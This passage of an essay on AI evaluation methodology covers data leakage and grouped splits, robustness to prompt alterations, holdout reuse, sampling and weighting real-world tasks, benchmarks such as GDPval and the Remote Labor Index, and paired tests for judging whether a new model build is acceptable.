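Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also found little difference between the splits when systems produced logical forms, another notation for the meaning of a question, instead of SQL. They suggest that the notation encourages models to learn how to combine parts. It may also matter that a split by logical form can put one question in the training set and another with the same SQL query in the test set. For example, "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share an SQL query but have different logical forms.

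*Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) tightens the earlier grouping rule by also masking table and column names, so that two queries with the same structure count as siblings even if they concern different columns. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes a split by database, in which the model sees none of the test databases during training.

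GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic are well-known variants of GSM8K, a popular public set of grade-school mathematics problems, but they hold out different things. GSM1k consists of new problems that people wrote in the same style. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models on GSM8K and GSM1k. Under one of its prompts, the largest drop was from 82.0% to 74.6%, for a small mathematics model. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 90.8% to 87.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell by 2.3 points, which chance could explain. GSM-Symbolic puts new numbers into 100 of the old problems, so it can show whether a score holds up when the numbers change, but a model that had memorized the originals would still have an advantage.

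Studies from 2026 find gaps of very different sizes. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, the random split overstated accuracy by between 0.8 and 8.6 points in all 24 comparisons of models that learn from the words in an item. The size of the gap depended on the model, so there is no standard correction to subtract from a published score. A method that copies the label of the most similar training item lost 8.6 and 8.0 points on two datasets when the leak was removed, while a fine-tuned language model lost 3.4 and 4.1. A baseline that always guesses the most common category barely changed, as expected, because it ignores the text.

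The most extreme case is in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026). The study trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell fine-tuned models apart. In a control, it compared two models fine-tuned on random data splits unrelated to honesty. The probe should have done no better than chance, but it was almost perfect. Some records of the models' activity were exact duplicates, and random assignment had put copies in both the probe's training and test data. Keeping duplicates together removed the leak.

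A random split and a grouped split may differ in more than leakage. For example, the grouped training set may be less varied. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) separated the effects of leakage and variety in an experiment with images of cervical cells, several of which came from the same microscope image. On one dataset, scores rose when the training data included cells from the same microscope images as the test cells, but not when it merely came from more microscope images. On a second dataset, the gap in scores between the random and grouped splits was twelve times as large, but the study did not repeat the experiment there, so it does not attribute that gap to leakage.

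The same study found that models benefited from siblings even when a probe detected little trace of the source image inside them, so inspecting the model can't replace a grouped split. The study recommends reporting the share of test items that have a sibling in training, which takes almost no effort. Its own groups may be too small, because the datasets identify images but not patients.

The comparison in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) was less controlled. The paper tested detectors of false answers about scientists, with several questions on each scientist, and compared splitting the data by scientist with splitting it by question. The test procedure also changed between the two splits, so the paper says only that the higher scores under the question split are compatible with leakage.

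### Two tests that lack a complete grouped holdout

SWE-bench Pro tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. Scale AI, which built it, divided the tasks by repository. Eleven repositories are public, 12 are held out, and 18 are private and belong to companies. Tasks from one repository share code, conventions and often authors, so the repository is the right unit to hold out for a claim about other repositories. If a team tunes its system only on the public tasks, the 12 held-out repositories can serve as a grouped test.

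The twelve repositories can be used to check for tuning only if Scale AI runs the test, because outsiders cannot see the tasks. Twelve repositories are also few, however many tasks they contain. The 18 company repositories are a weaker check on tuning, since a lower score there could also mean that commercial code is harder.

Broken tasks complicate any comparison between the sets. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Suppose that 20% of the held-out tasks are broken, that systems always fail broken tasks, and that a system solves 60% of sound tasks in both sets. It would score 42% on the public set and 48% on the held-out set. If tuning then raised its public score by 6 points, the two scores would match and the comparison would not reveal the overstatement. A grouped split does not correct for broken tasks, so someone has to audit both sets.

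*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) discloses both clustering and possible leakage. Yin trained a language model to refuse when the evidence does not support the claim a user wants to act on. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100%, based on 40 rated answers from each version of the model. The 95% interval for the trained model has a lower bound of 91.2%.

According to an appendix, the answers came from only eight task templates, with 20 repeats of each, and the intervals do not account for this. In the worst case, all answers to a template agree, so the trained model succeeds on eight of eight templates and the original on two of eight. The same interval formula then gives 68% to 100% for the trained model and 7% to 59% for the original. These intervals still do not overlap, so clustering alone is unlikely to explain the improvement on tasks like these.

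The second problem, which is more serious for any wider claim, is that the 1,063 training prompts came from the same eight task families as the test. Yin also found no record of a check for overlap between individual items. The only explicit holdout is five well-founded claims, which the model rightly accepted. They test only whether it refuses too much. To test whether it recognises a new kind of bad evidence, Yin would have to train on some families and test on others.

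### Holding out a whole type of alteration

Evaluators often alter questions in ways that should not change the answer, for example by adding typos or irrelevant text. If engineers tune a system until typos no longer harm it, a test with new typos shows only that it handles typos. To support a claim about alterations in general, evaluators need to test the system on a type of alteration that the engineers never used.

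In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how far one type of alteration can substitute for another. They altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in four broad ways. For each way, the table gives the loss of accuracy from the most harmful alteration, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added material, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
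|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 would look robust if tested only with extra characters, and so would Llama if tested only with paraphrases. The exact figures call for some caution because each is the worst result in its category, and a category with more alterations has more chances to produce a bad one. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once.

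An average can also hide the effect of an alteration. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. They tested eight models on four benchmarks, running each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it. They then computed the net change, which is the average change in accuracy, and the item-level movement, which is the average size of the changes on individual questions, ignoring direction. If one question gains 20 points and another loses 20, the changes cancel and the net change is zero, but the item-level movement is 20 points.

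Across the 32 pairs of model and benchmark, Reynolds reports a median absolute net change of 0.68 points and a median item-level movement of 6.78 points. Some of that movement is noise between runs. After subtracting the noise that Zhang and colleagues estimated for each pair, the median movement is about 4 points, still several times the net change. The 32 pairs describe one dataset rather than 32 replications, because all eight models answered the same questions and some of the models are related.

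Zhang and colleagues also tried adding random tokens, web pages and unrelated questions. On gpt-5.4, the question-by-question changes caused by two different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on one benchmark and 0.24 on another. Noise lowers such correlations, but probably not this far on the first benchmark, where two halves of the runs with made-up words had a correlation of 0.73.

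The length of the distraction also mattered. The changes from 10 made-up tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with the changes from 100, but only 0.08 with the changes from 10,000. For a system tuned on short distractions, long ones might therefore be close to a new type of alteration. This evidence is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues did not tune anything. A direct test would be to tune a system on some types and measure how much of the improvement carries over to another.

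That test has to hold out items as well as a type of alteration. If the engineers tune on a question with typos and the evaluator then tests a paraphrase of it, the system may do well because it has adapted to the question. The evaluator can compare four combinations by pairing familiar and new questions with familiar and new types of alteration. Only the results for new questions with a new type support a claim about that combination. If the system does poorly on that combination, the other three help to locate the cause.

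Holding out only one type of alteration gives a sample of one. The evaluator can instead hold out each type in turn while the engineers tune from scratch on the others, which gives one result per type, but there are often only four or five types. The evaluator should also report accuracy under the alteration and not just the change it causes. As Reynolds points out, a question that the model gets wrong both with and without the alteration looks perfectly stable.

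### When a grouped split is too pessimistic

Ecologists have argued about grouped splits for years. They often use cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and, for each part, fits a model on the others and tests it on that one. A random division puts nearby places, which tend to be alike, in both the fitting and the test data. Blocked cross-validation leaves out whole regions instead.

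Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommended blocking wherever data have such a structure and considered it nearly always the better choice for predicting new data. They also warned that leaving out a region may force the model to extrapolate to conditions missing from its training data, which can make the estimate of its error too high.

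Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They wanted to measure the accuracy of a map of a region that the sample already covered. In a numerical experiment on mapping forest biomass, ordinary cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation, which underestimated the map's accuracy. Both did badly when the sample points were strongly clustered, but spatial cross-validation did worse. They recommended testing the map on a random sample of locations from the whole region.

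Much of the disagreement is about where the model will be used. When someone fills in a map, most unobserved points have an observed neighbour, so it is fair for test points to have one too. This isn't the case when someone applies a model to another continent. I don't think either paper settles which split an AI evaluation needs.

 The choice depends on which cases the evaluation is meant to cover.

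The firm's 90% score is the relevant one if its lawyers will keep using the same 100 templates with new names and dates, and the grouped test is then too pessimistic. If they will write new templates, the relevant score is 84%. If 60% of future requests will follow a known template, the expected accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 84%, or 87.6%. The evaluator can report both scores and the proportion of target cases whose template also appears in the development data, so that readers with a different mix of requests can recalculate the expected accuracy.

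Finegan-Dollak and colleagues take the same view of text-to-SQL. If a dataset covers everything users will want to know, the question split properly tests whether a system can handle different wording. The query split tests new requests within a familiar subject, and the database split tests unfamiliar databases.

### Repeated use of a holdout

A grouped holdout gives unbiased scores only until someone acts on its results. Suppose the engineers try 20 equally accurate prompts, run each on 1,000 independent test questions and keep the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the errors in the 20 scores were unrelated, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by an average of 1.87 standard errors, or 2.2 points.

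Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the excess. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves to 1.1 points. Clustering increases it again. On the 40 client files, where the standard error was 3.1 points, choosing among 20 prompts would add about 2.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when they looked for the questions on which irrelevant text hurt performance most. On one benchmark, gpt-5.4 appeared to lose 36.8 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. When they chose the questions using half of the runs and measured the loss on the other half, it was 29.0 points. Part of the larger figure came from bad luck in the runs used to choose the questions.

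Reusing a test set does not always do much damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the models kept nearly the same order, and models that scored higher on the old tests tended to lose less. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test images, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. The new images were probably somewhat harder. But both benchmarks had at least 10,000 test images, and a test with 20 client files gives much less protection against overfitting from reuse.

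Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed limiting what each use of the holdout reveals in *The reusable holdout*. Their method returns the development score unless the holdout score differs from it by more than a threshold, and it adds random noise to the comparison. The holdout can then be used safely many more times, but the guarantee requires many independent cases. With few groups, it is more practical to log every use, return only a pass or a fail, and reserve some unused groups for the final claim. Once the engineers choose a prompt based on its test score, those test groups become development data, and an unbiased score for that prompt requires new groups.

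## Sampling outside tasks by a written rule

A grouped holdout shows how well a score carries over to new questions from the same benchmark. It can't show how well a system does professional work, because the held-out questions come from the same source as the rest and follow the same rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model that struggles with larger numbers could still do well. It could do equally well on AIME questions held out from all tuning, because those have easy numbers too.

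All 1,000 legal questions supply the legal text, and splitting them differently doesn't remove this limitation. A lawyer who asks for a research memo usually expects the system to find the law, check that it is current and cite it.

Keeping the test data secret doesn't solve this problem either. In July, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers cannot see. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and a task for each, and NIST runs the models. This greatly reduces the risk that a model has trained on the test questions. The first three tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

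According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), NIST will at first choose data providers by how easy their tests are to integrate and how much impact it expects from them. This is a sensible way to start a programme, but it does not produce a representative sample of tasks. For a claim about other tasks, the sample size is three, however many images the datasets contain. The programme's Q&A, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, but adds that some generalization might become possible once there are many datasets.

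Reynolds recounts that some vendors of AI legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools base their answers on retrieved documents. The vendors had not sampled any work to support this broad claim. Magesh and colleagues (2025) then ran a preregistered study, recording their plan before collecting results, and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

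A single hallucination would have refuted the vendors' claim, so for that purpose it hardly matters how the researchers chose their queries. But those queries may be easier or harder than a law firm's own requests, so a firm that wants to know how often a tool will hallucinate on its requests can find out only by sampling them.

### From a population to a sample

Suppose an insurer wants to know how often an AI system would write an acceptable reply to a customer's complaint. The target population is every complaint that customers sent in writing last year. (Whether next year's complaints will be similar is a separate question.)

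The insurer needs a sampling frame, the list from which it will draw cases. Its complaints log is the obvious choice if it is complete. If one branch answers complaints by email and never logs them, those complaints have no chance of selection, and no later correction can make up for that. The insurer must either add them to the list or limit its claim to logged complaints. It should also remove duplicates, because a complaint that appears twice has twice the chance of selection.

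The inclusion rule might admit every complaint from a policyholder except those withdrawn within a day. It should be clear enough that two people applying it to the log would keep the same entries. The insurer also records how many complaints each exclusion removes, because every exclusion narrows the claim. If the rule left out complicated complaints, for example, the score would apply only to simple ones, even if the rule was clear.

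Of the 10,000 complaints that remain, 9,000 concern bills or delays and 1,000 concern refused claims. A single random sample of 200 complaints would include only about 20 about refused claims, where a bad reply does the most harm. The insurer therefore treats the two groups as strata and draws a separate random sample of 100 complaints from each.

If a few customers sent many of the complaints, the insurer should sample customers first and compute the standard error by customer. If it then takes one complaint from each sampled customer, a complaint from someone who sent ten is a tenth as likely to be chosen as a complaint from someone who sent one, and the analysis has to account for this.

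Before the system runs, experienced staff list what an acceptable reply to each sampled complaint must contain. Someone who writes the criteria after reading a fluent reply may overlook a point the reply leaves out.

### Weighting the results

Suppose the system writes acceptable replies to 90 of the 100 complaints about bills and delays and to 50 of the 100 about refused claims. The unweighted mean is 70%, but refused claims make up half the sample and only a tenth of the population.

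Each complaint about a bill or delay had a 1-in-90 chance of selection, so it stands for 90 complaints. Each complaint about a refused claim had a 1-in-10 chance, so it stands for ten. Weighting every case by the inverse of its selection probability gives:

(90 × 90 + 50 × 10)/10,000 = 86%

The unweighted mean is 16 points too low, and drawing more complaints in the same proportions would not correct this. The weighted rate has a standard error of 2.7 points. This is the square root of the sum, over the strata, of W² × p(1 − p)/n, where W is the stratum's share of the population, p is its success rate and n is the number of cases drawn from it.

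The table compares three ways of dividing 200 complaints between the strata.

| Bills and delays | Refused claims | Unweighted mean | Weighted rate | Standard error of weighted rate | Standard error for refused claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 86% | 86% | 2.3 | 11.2 |
| 150 | 50 | 80% | 86% | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 70% | 86% | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The unweighted mean is right only when the sample has the same proportions as the population. Drawing 50 complaints about refused claims instead of 20 makes the estimate for that stratum much more precise while barely reducing the precision of the overall rate.

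Some sampled cases will be unusable, perhaps because customers refuse permission or documents are missing. Suppose the insurer can score only 80 of the 100 complaints about bills and delays, and 72 of the 80 replies are acceptable. The success rate among the scored complaints is still 90%. But the overall rate would be about 70% if the system would have failed on all 20 unscored complaints, and about 88% if it would have succeeded on all of them. The same loss among refused claims would give a range of only 85% to 87%, because that stratum has a tenth of the weight.

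The true value is probably well inside these extremes. Readers can calculate the extremes only if the insurer reports how many cases it lost from each stratum. Replacing the missing complaints would bring the sample back to 100 but would not remove the uncertainty, because the replacements would also come from customers who gave permission.

### How benchmarks choose their items

Few benchmarks come close to this procedure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About one in six (17.1%) used random sampling, including 7.0% that used no other sampling method.

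A random sample represents only the list it was drawn from, and that list may be the wrong one for the claim. One benchmark in the review tests whether models can rewrite informal text as academic prose, and it took its samples from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The text in that database may differ from the drafts that people ask a model to improve.

It is less clear how many benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are easiest to get. Bean and colleagues report in their results that 12.3% used only this method and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which would make 39.3%, but their recommendations give 27.0% as though it were the total. The safest reading is that at least 27% used it to some extent.

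These percentages are shares of papers, and they overlap because one benchmark can use several methods. Some of the counts in an appendix add up to 455 instead of 445, but the difference is too small to matter. Disagreement between reviewers matters more, and another team might have arrived at noticeably different figures. When two reviewers classified the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

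### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from October 2025 go further than most in using real work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used US economic statistics to select the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work.

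The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from freelance projects. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, ruled out 21, and advertised in the other 43 for people willing to sell samples of past work. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers. After reviewing these and adding some work from elsewhere, they had a final set of 240 projects.

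| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Large US sectors and their highest-paying digital occupations, by total pay | Upwork's categories of freelance work |
| Groups covered | 44 occupations | 23 of 64 Upwork categories |
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Main exclusions | Physical work, confidential data, proprietary software, communication with other people | Physical work, contact with clients, teamwork, results that a web page cannot display |
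| What counts as success | An expert ranks the AI's work level with or above a professional's | Reviewers find it at least as good as a professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6%, on the public tasks | 2.5% |

Both benchmarks are meant to measure real, economically valuable work, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both. The best score on one was 19 times the best score on the other. The two benchmarks sample different work and define success differently. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and web search, whereas the projects in their own benchmark include a lot of design, video, audio and architecture. A claim that AI can do half of professional work, or hardly any of it, is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the work.

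The scores also go out of date quickly. GDPval's 47.6% is the score of Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in the nine months before July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

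Both teams wrote down how they chose occupations or categories, so another team could repeat those steps, but neither drew its tasks at random. In GDPval, experts decided which parts of their work to turn into tasks, and freelancers decided which projects to sell to the Remote Labor Index. Nobody knows the probability that a given piece of work would enter either benchmark, so it can't be used to compute weights.

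Mazeika and colleagues call their benchmark highly representative of remote knowledge work. As evidence, they show that its projects took about as long to complete as a random sample of Upwork jobs. This check is useful, and few benchmarks have a similar one, but projects that take equally long can still differ in how hard they are for an AI system.

The exclusions probably raise the score in some ways and lower it in others, so it is hard to say how the score would change if the benchmark covered all of Upwork. Leaving out projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team may make the remaining work easier for AI systems. But Mazeika and colleagues also left out back-end software development, because reviewers could not easily assess it on their web platform. They note that AI systems already do relatively well at software tasks, so this exclusion may lower the score.

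GDPval's tasks come with all the background information a professional would otherwise have to gather. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt contained less of this information. In Epoch AI's review of economic benchmarks, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions.

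GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, so a plain average gives a small occupation as much influence as a large one. An estimate for the whole workforce would need to weight occupations by size. The choice of weights can change a result substantially. On the Remote Labor Index, Manus, the best system at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total price of all projects ($1,720 of $143,991).

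Repeated grading can make the sample look larger than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three experts grade every output, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. If all of these were independent, the standard error of the 47.6% score would be 1.1 points. If the nine comparisons for a task always agreed, it would be 3.4 points. The actual standard error is between these figures, or higher if results are correlated across tasks from the same expert or occupation.

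The two teams also handled the scoring criteria differently from the insurer. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed criteria for each project but found that an output could meet all of them and still fall short of professional standards. Instead, they asked reviewers the same general question about every project and gave them the professional's work for comparison. This method still fixes the standard before anyone sees an AI output, but leaves more to the reviewers' judgement.

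Reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, mostly on failures, because almost every output failed. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, since two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce better work.

Larger or more specialised sets of tasks have similar limits. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks derived from a US government list of the work done in each occupation. They included only text-based tasks that a language model could address, so their results provide little evidence about the rest of those jobs.

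For *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) worked with school social workers who use chatbots to prepare for meetings with teachers. The social workers described who uses the chatbot and what their requests contain, and a language model then generated test requests to fit the description. This method can produce realistic cases without exposing confidential records, and it can cover rare situations. But how often each situation appears depends on the language model, so the average score does not estimate how often the chatbot would help in practice unless someone knows the real frequencies and weights the cases to match.

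### Standard errors without a random draw

The usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 11% to 21% around Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index. A critic could call this interval invalid because the formula assumes that the projects were drawn at random from a wider population, and they were not. The same objection applies to almost every interval meant to generalize beyond the questions in a benchmark.

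The critic's objection does not apply to the insurer, which set each complaint's chance of selection. Those chances justify the standard error whatever the complaints are like. Statisticians call this design-based inference. The critic is right that it can't be used when people simply write or collect the items.

Model-based inference offers another justification. The analyst assumes that the observed and unobserved tasks follow the same statistical model, after allowing for features the model includes, such as the type of task. If this is true, the scores on the observed tasks can predict the scores on the others, and the standard error measures the uncertainty of the prediction. The interval is only as credible as this assumption, which fails if the tasks in the benchmark differ from the rest in a way that affects the score but is left out of the model.

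Suppose half of the tasks in a profession are self-contained and half depend on things only colleagues know. An AI system succeeds on 80% of the self-contained tasks and 40% of the others, so its true success rate is 60%. The professionals who contribute to a benchmark are three times as likely to offer a self-contained task as one of the others, because self-contained tasks are easier to write down. About 75% of the benchmark's tasks are then self-contained, and the system scores about 70%.

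The 95% interval runs from 67% to 73% with 1,000 tasks and from 69% to 71% with 10,000, and neither interval contains the true rate.

If the evaluator recorded which tasks were self-contained and knew that they make up half of the profession's work, weighting the two groups equally would give 60% without any random draw. This is the strongest form of the model-based reply, but it requires the evaluator to know which features matter and how common they are in the population. If nobody recorded whether tasks were self-contained, the evaluator could not detect the mistake from the scores.

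A tool from clinical trials, the estimand, can at least make such assumptions explicit. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, recommend that evaluators first define the estimand, which is the exact quantity they want to estimate. To do this, evaluators choose the population, how to obtain and handle data, how to measure performance on each case, and how to combine those measures into one result. Only then do they choose a formula for the estimate and another for its uncertainty.

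Binette and Reiter show that leaving the population vague can change which of two models looks better. On a benchmark that tests whether models follow formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama therefore has the higher average if easy questions make up more than about 53% of the population, and Mistral does if they make up less. More testing cannot settle which model is better at formatting until someone specifies the mix of questions.

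Random sampling can also go wrong if the evaluator draws the wrong units. In another of Binette and Reiter's examples, two models sort 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. Accuracy is measured on pairs of photographs, since a model has to group pictures of the same person and separate pictures of different people. Model A scores 0.87 on the full set and model B scores 0.73. But when Binette and Reiter repeatedly drew ten people at random and scored the models on only their photographs, model B looked better 66% of the time. A model could confuse each photograph with 390 pictures of other people in the full set, but with only 90 in the smaller sets, so sampling people made this kind of error much rarer than in the population.

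Their third example shows how a random sample can miss rare but very large errors. A linear model and a decision tree predict house values in 20,640 districts of California. The linear model is much worse overall because its predictions for a few unusual districts are far off, sometimes by millions of dollars. Most random samples of 2,000 districts contain too few of these to reveal the problem, and comparing the models on a sample of that size favoured the linear model 75% of the time. Binette and Reiter suggest stratified or weighted sampling, so that an evaluator could include more of the unusual districts and then correct for their overrepresentation.

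A small random sample can provide some evidence of whether a convenient sample represents the population, which defining an estimand cannot do. In the example of the profession in which half the tasks are self-contained, an estimate from 200 randomly drawn tasks would have a standard error of 3.5 points. Comparing it with the result from the 1,000 contributed tasks would show a statistically significant difference about three times in four. If the two results disagree, the evaluator should rely on the random sample for the overall rate and can still use the contributed tasks to study where the system fails.

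## Transfer to a new build or a different model lineage

A random sample of last year's complaints shows how often one build writes an acceptable reply. If the vendor then swaps the model, edits the prompt or adds documents to the retrieval index, the sampled complaints still represent the same population, but the scored replies came from a system the insurer no longer uses. How well the old result applies to the new build depends on what changed.

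### From another run to another lineage

Changes range from running the same build again to switching to a model from another lineage. In every case the evaluator can reuse the test items and scoring criteria, as long as nobody tuned the new system on them. The old scores become less useful as the change gets larger.

| Change | Remaining use of the old scores | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
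| Another run | They estimate the same accuracy | Nothing, though more runs reduce run noise |
| New settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort or a token limit | A rough guide to which items are hard | Accuracy and run-to-run variation on the same items |
| New prompt or retrieval index | Evidence of what the underlying model can do | Accuracy of the whole system, especially on items that depend on the changed text |
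| Later checkpoint (a version saved later in training) | A starting guess and a list of failures to recheck | Every rate that a decision depends on, including refusals and harmful outputs |
| New model in the same lineage | A list of likely weaknesses | Everything, including how well judges and error checks still work |
| Model from another lineage | A rough guide to which items AI systems find hard | Everything |

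The table orders changes by how much of the system is new, but a small change can have a large effect. In one set of hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Removing this limit doesn't change a model's weights, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that recent models then succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle.

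Switching to a different lineage can change results even on simple reading tasks. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had one model from each of seven developers score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls for qualities such as sentiment and clarity. Every model received the same text and instructions. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the transcripts was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.23 for the proportion of specific words, although the instructions spelled out what to count. For some measures, the choice of model reversed the direction of the relationship between scores and stock returns. Newer models disagreed less, but still substantially.

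### One name, several builds

An evaluator can also move to a new build without knowing it. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes and that the model weights had not changed.

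According to LeadDev, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 to make the tool respond faster. From March 26, a bug made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning mid-session. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting responses between tool calls to 25 words, then withdrew it four days later because coding quality had suffered.

Anthropic acknowledges that neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. A test of short tasks would probably miss a bug that appears only in long sessions, no matter how many tasks it had.

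The same model name can also cover different builds at different hosting companies. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked models for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favourite colour, and compared how often each answer came up. Of 34 pairs of companies hosting a model under the same name, ten differed more in their answers than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. A host may have compressed the weights or installed an update. The answers show that the builds behave differently, but not which is more accurate.

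*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of how AI access affects people's performance, recommends fixing the model version throughout the study and treating any update as a threat to the result. For ordinary evaluations, it makes sense to record the version, settings, prompt, host and date with every score.

### Testing an update

When a new build arrives, the evaluator should run the old and new builds on the same held-out items and analyse the difference on each item. Suppose the law firm does this with its 1,000 questions, and assume for now that the questions are independent.

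| | New build right | New build wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old build right | 775 | 45 |
| Old build wrong | 35 | 145 |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 81%. The builds disagree on 80 questions, so the disagreement rate, d, is 0.08. If D is the change in accuracy, here −0.01, and n is the number of questions, then:

standard error of D = √(d − D²)/√n

This gives a standard error of 0.9 points and a 95% interval from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.8. If the firm ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, the interval would run from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 2.4.

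Before either build runs, the firm sets a margin, the largest loss it will accept, because a margin chosen after seeing the interval would not be good evidence that the new build is acceptable. In a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points, the new build passes because the whole interval lies above −3. A full equivalence test also sets an upper limit, which is useful for measures such as the refusal rate, where a large change in either direction could be a problem. The firm should base the margin on the consequences of the additional errors, which for a 3-point loss would be 30 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

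A statistically insignificant difference doesn't establish that the builds are equivalent, as the table shows, though many evaluators rely on this check instead. In the first row, the new build misses seven questions that the old build answered correctly and correctly answers four that the old build missed. The third row has the same proportions as the 1,000-question test.

| Questions | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Within the 3-point margin? |
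|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.0 | −9.5 to +3.5 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | −2.8 to +0.8 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 | Yes | Yes |

The test with 100 questions finds no significant difference, but the new build could still be 9 points worse. If a firm approved every update that showed no significant loss, it could get almost any update through by running a small enough test. The test with 20,000 questions detects a real loss, but one smaller than the firm cares about.

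The firm can estimate in advance how many questions it needs. If the builds are equally accurate, the new build has about an 80% chance of passing with n = 7.84 × d/margin² questions. If d is 0.08, a 3-point margin requires about 700 independent questions, and a 1-point margin requires nearly 6,300.

If the questions share client files, clustering could change the result. A design effect of 2 would widen the interval for the 1,000 questions to between −3.5 and +1.5, and the new build would no longer pass.

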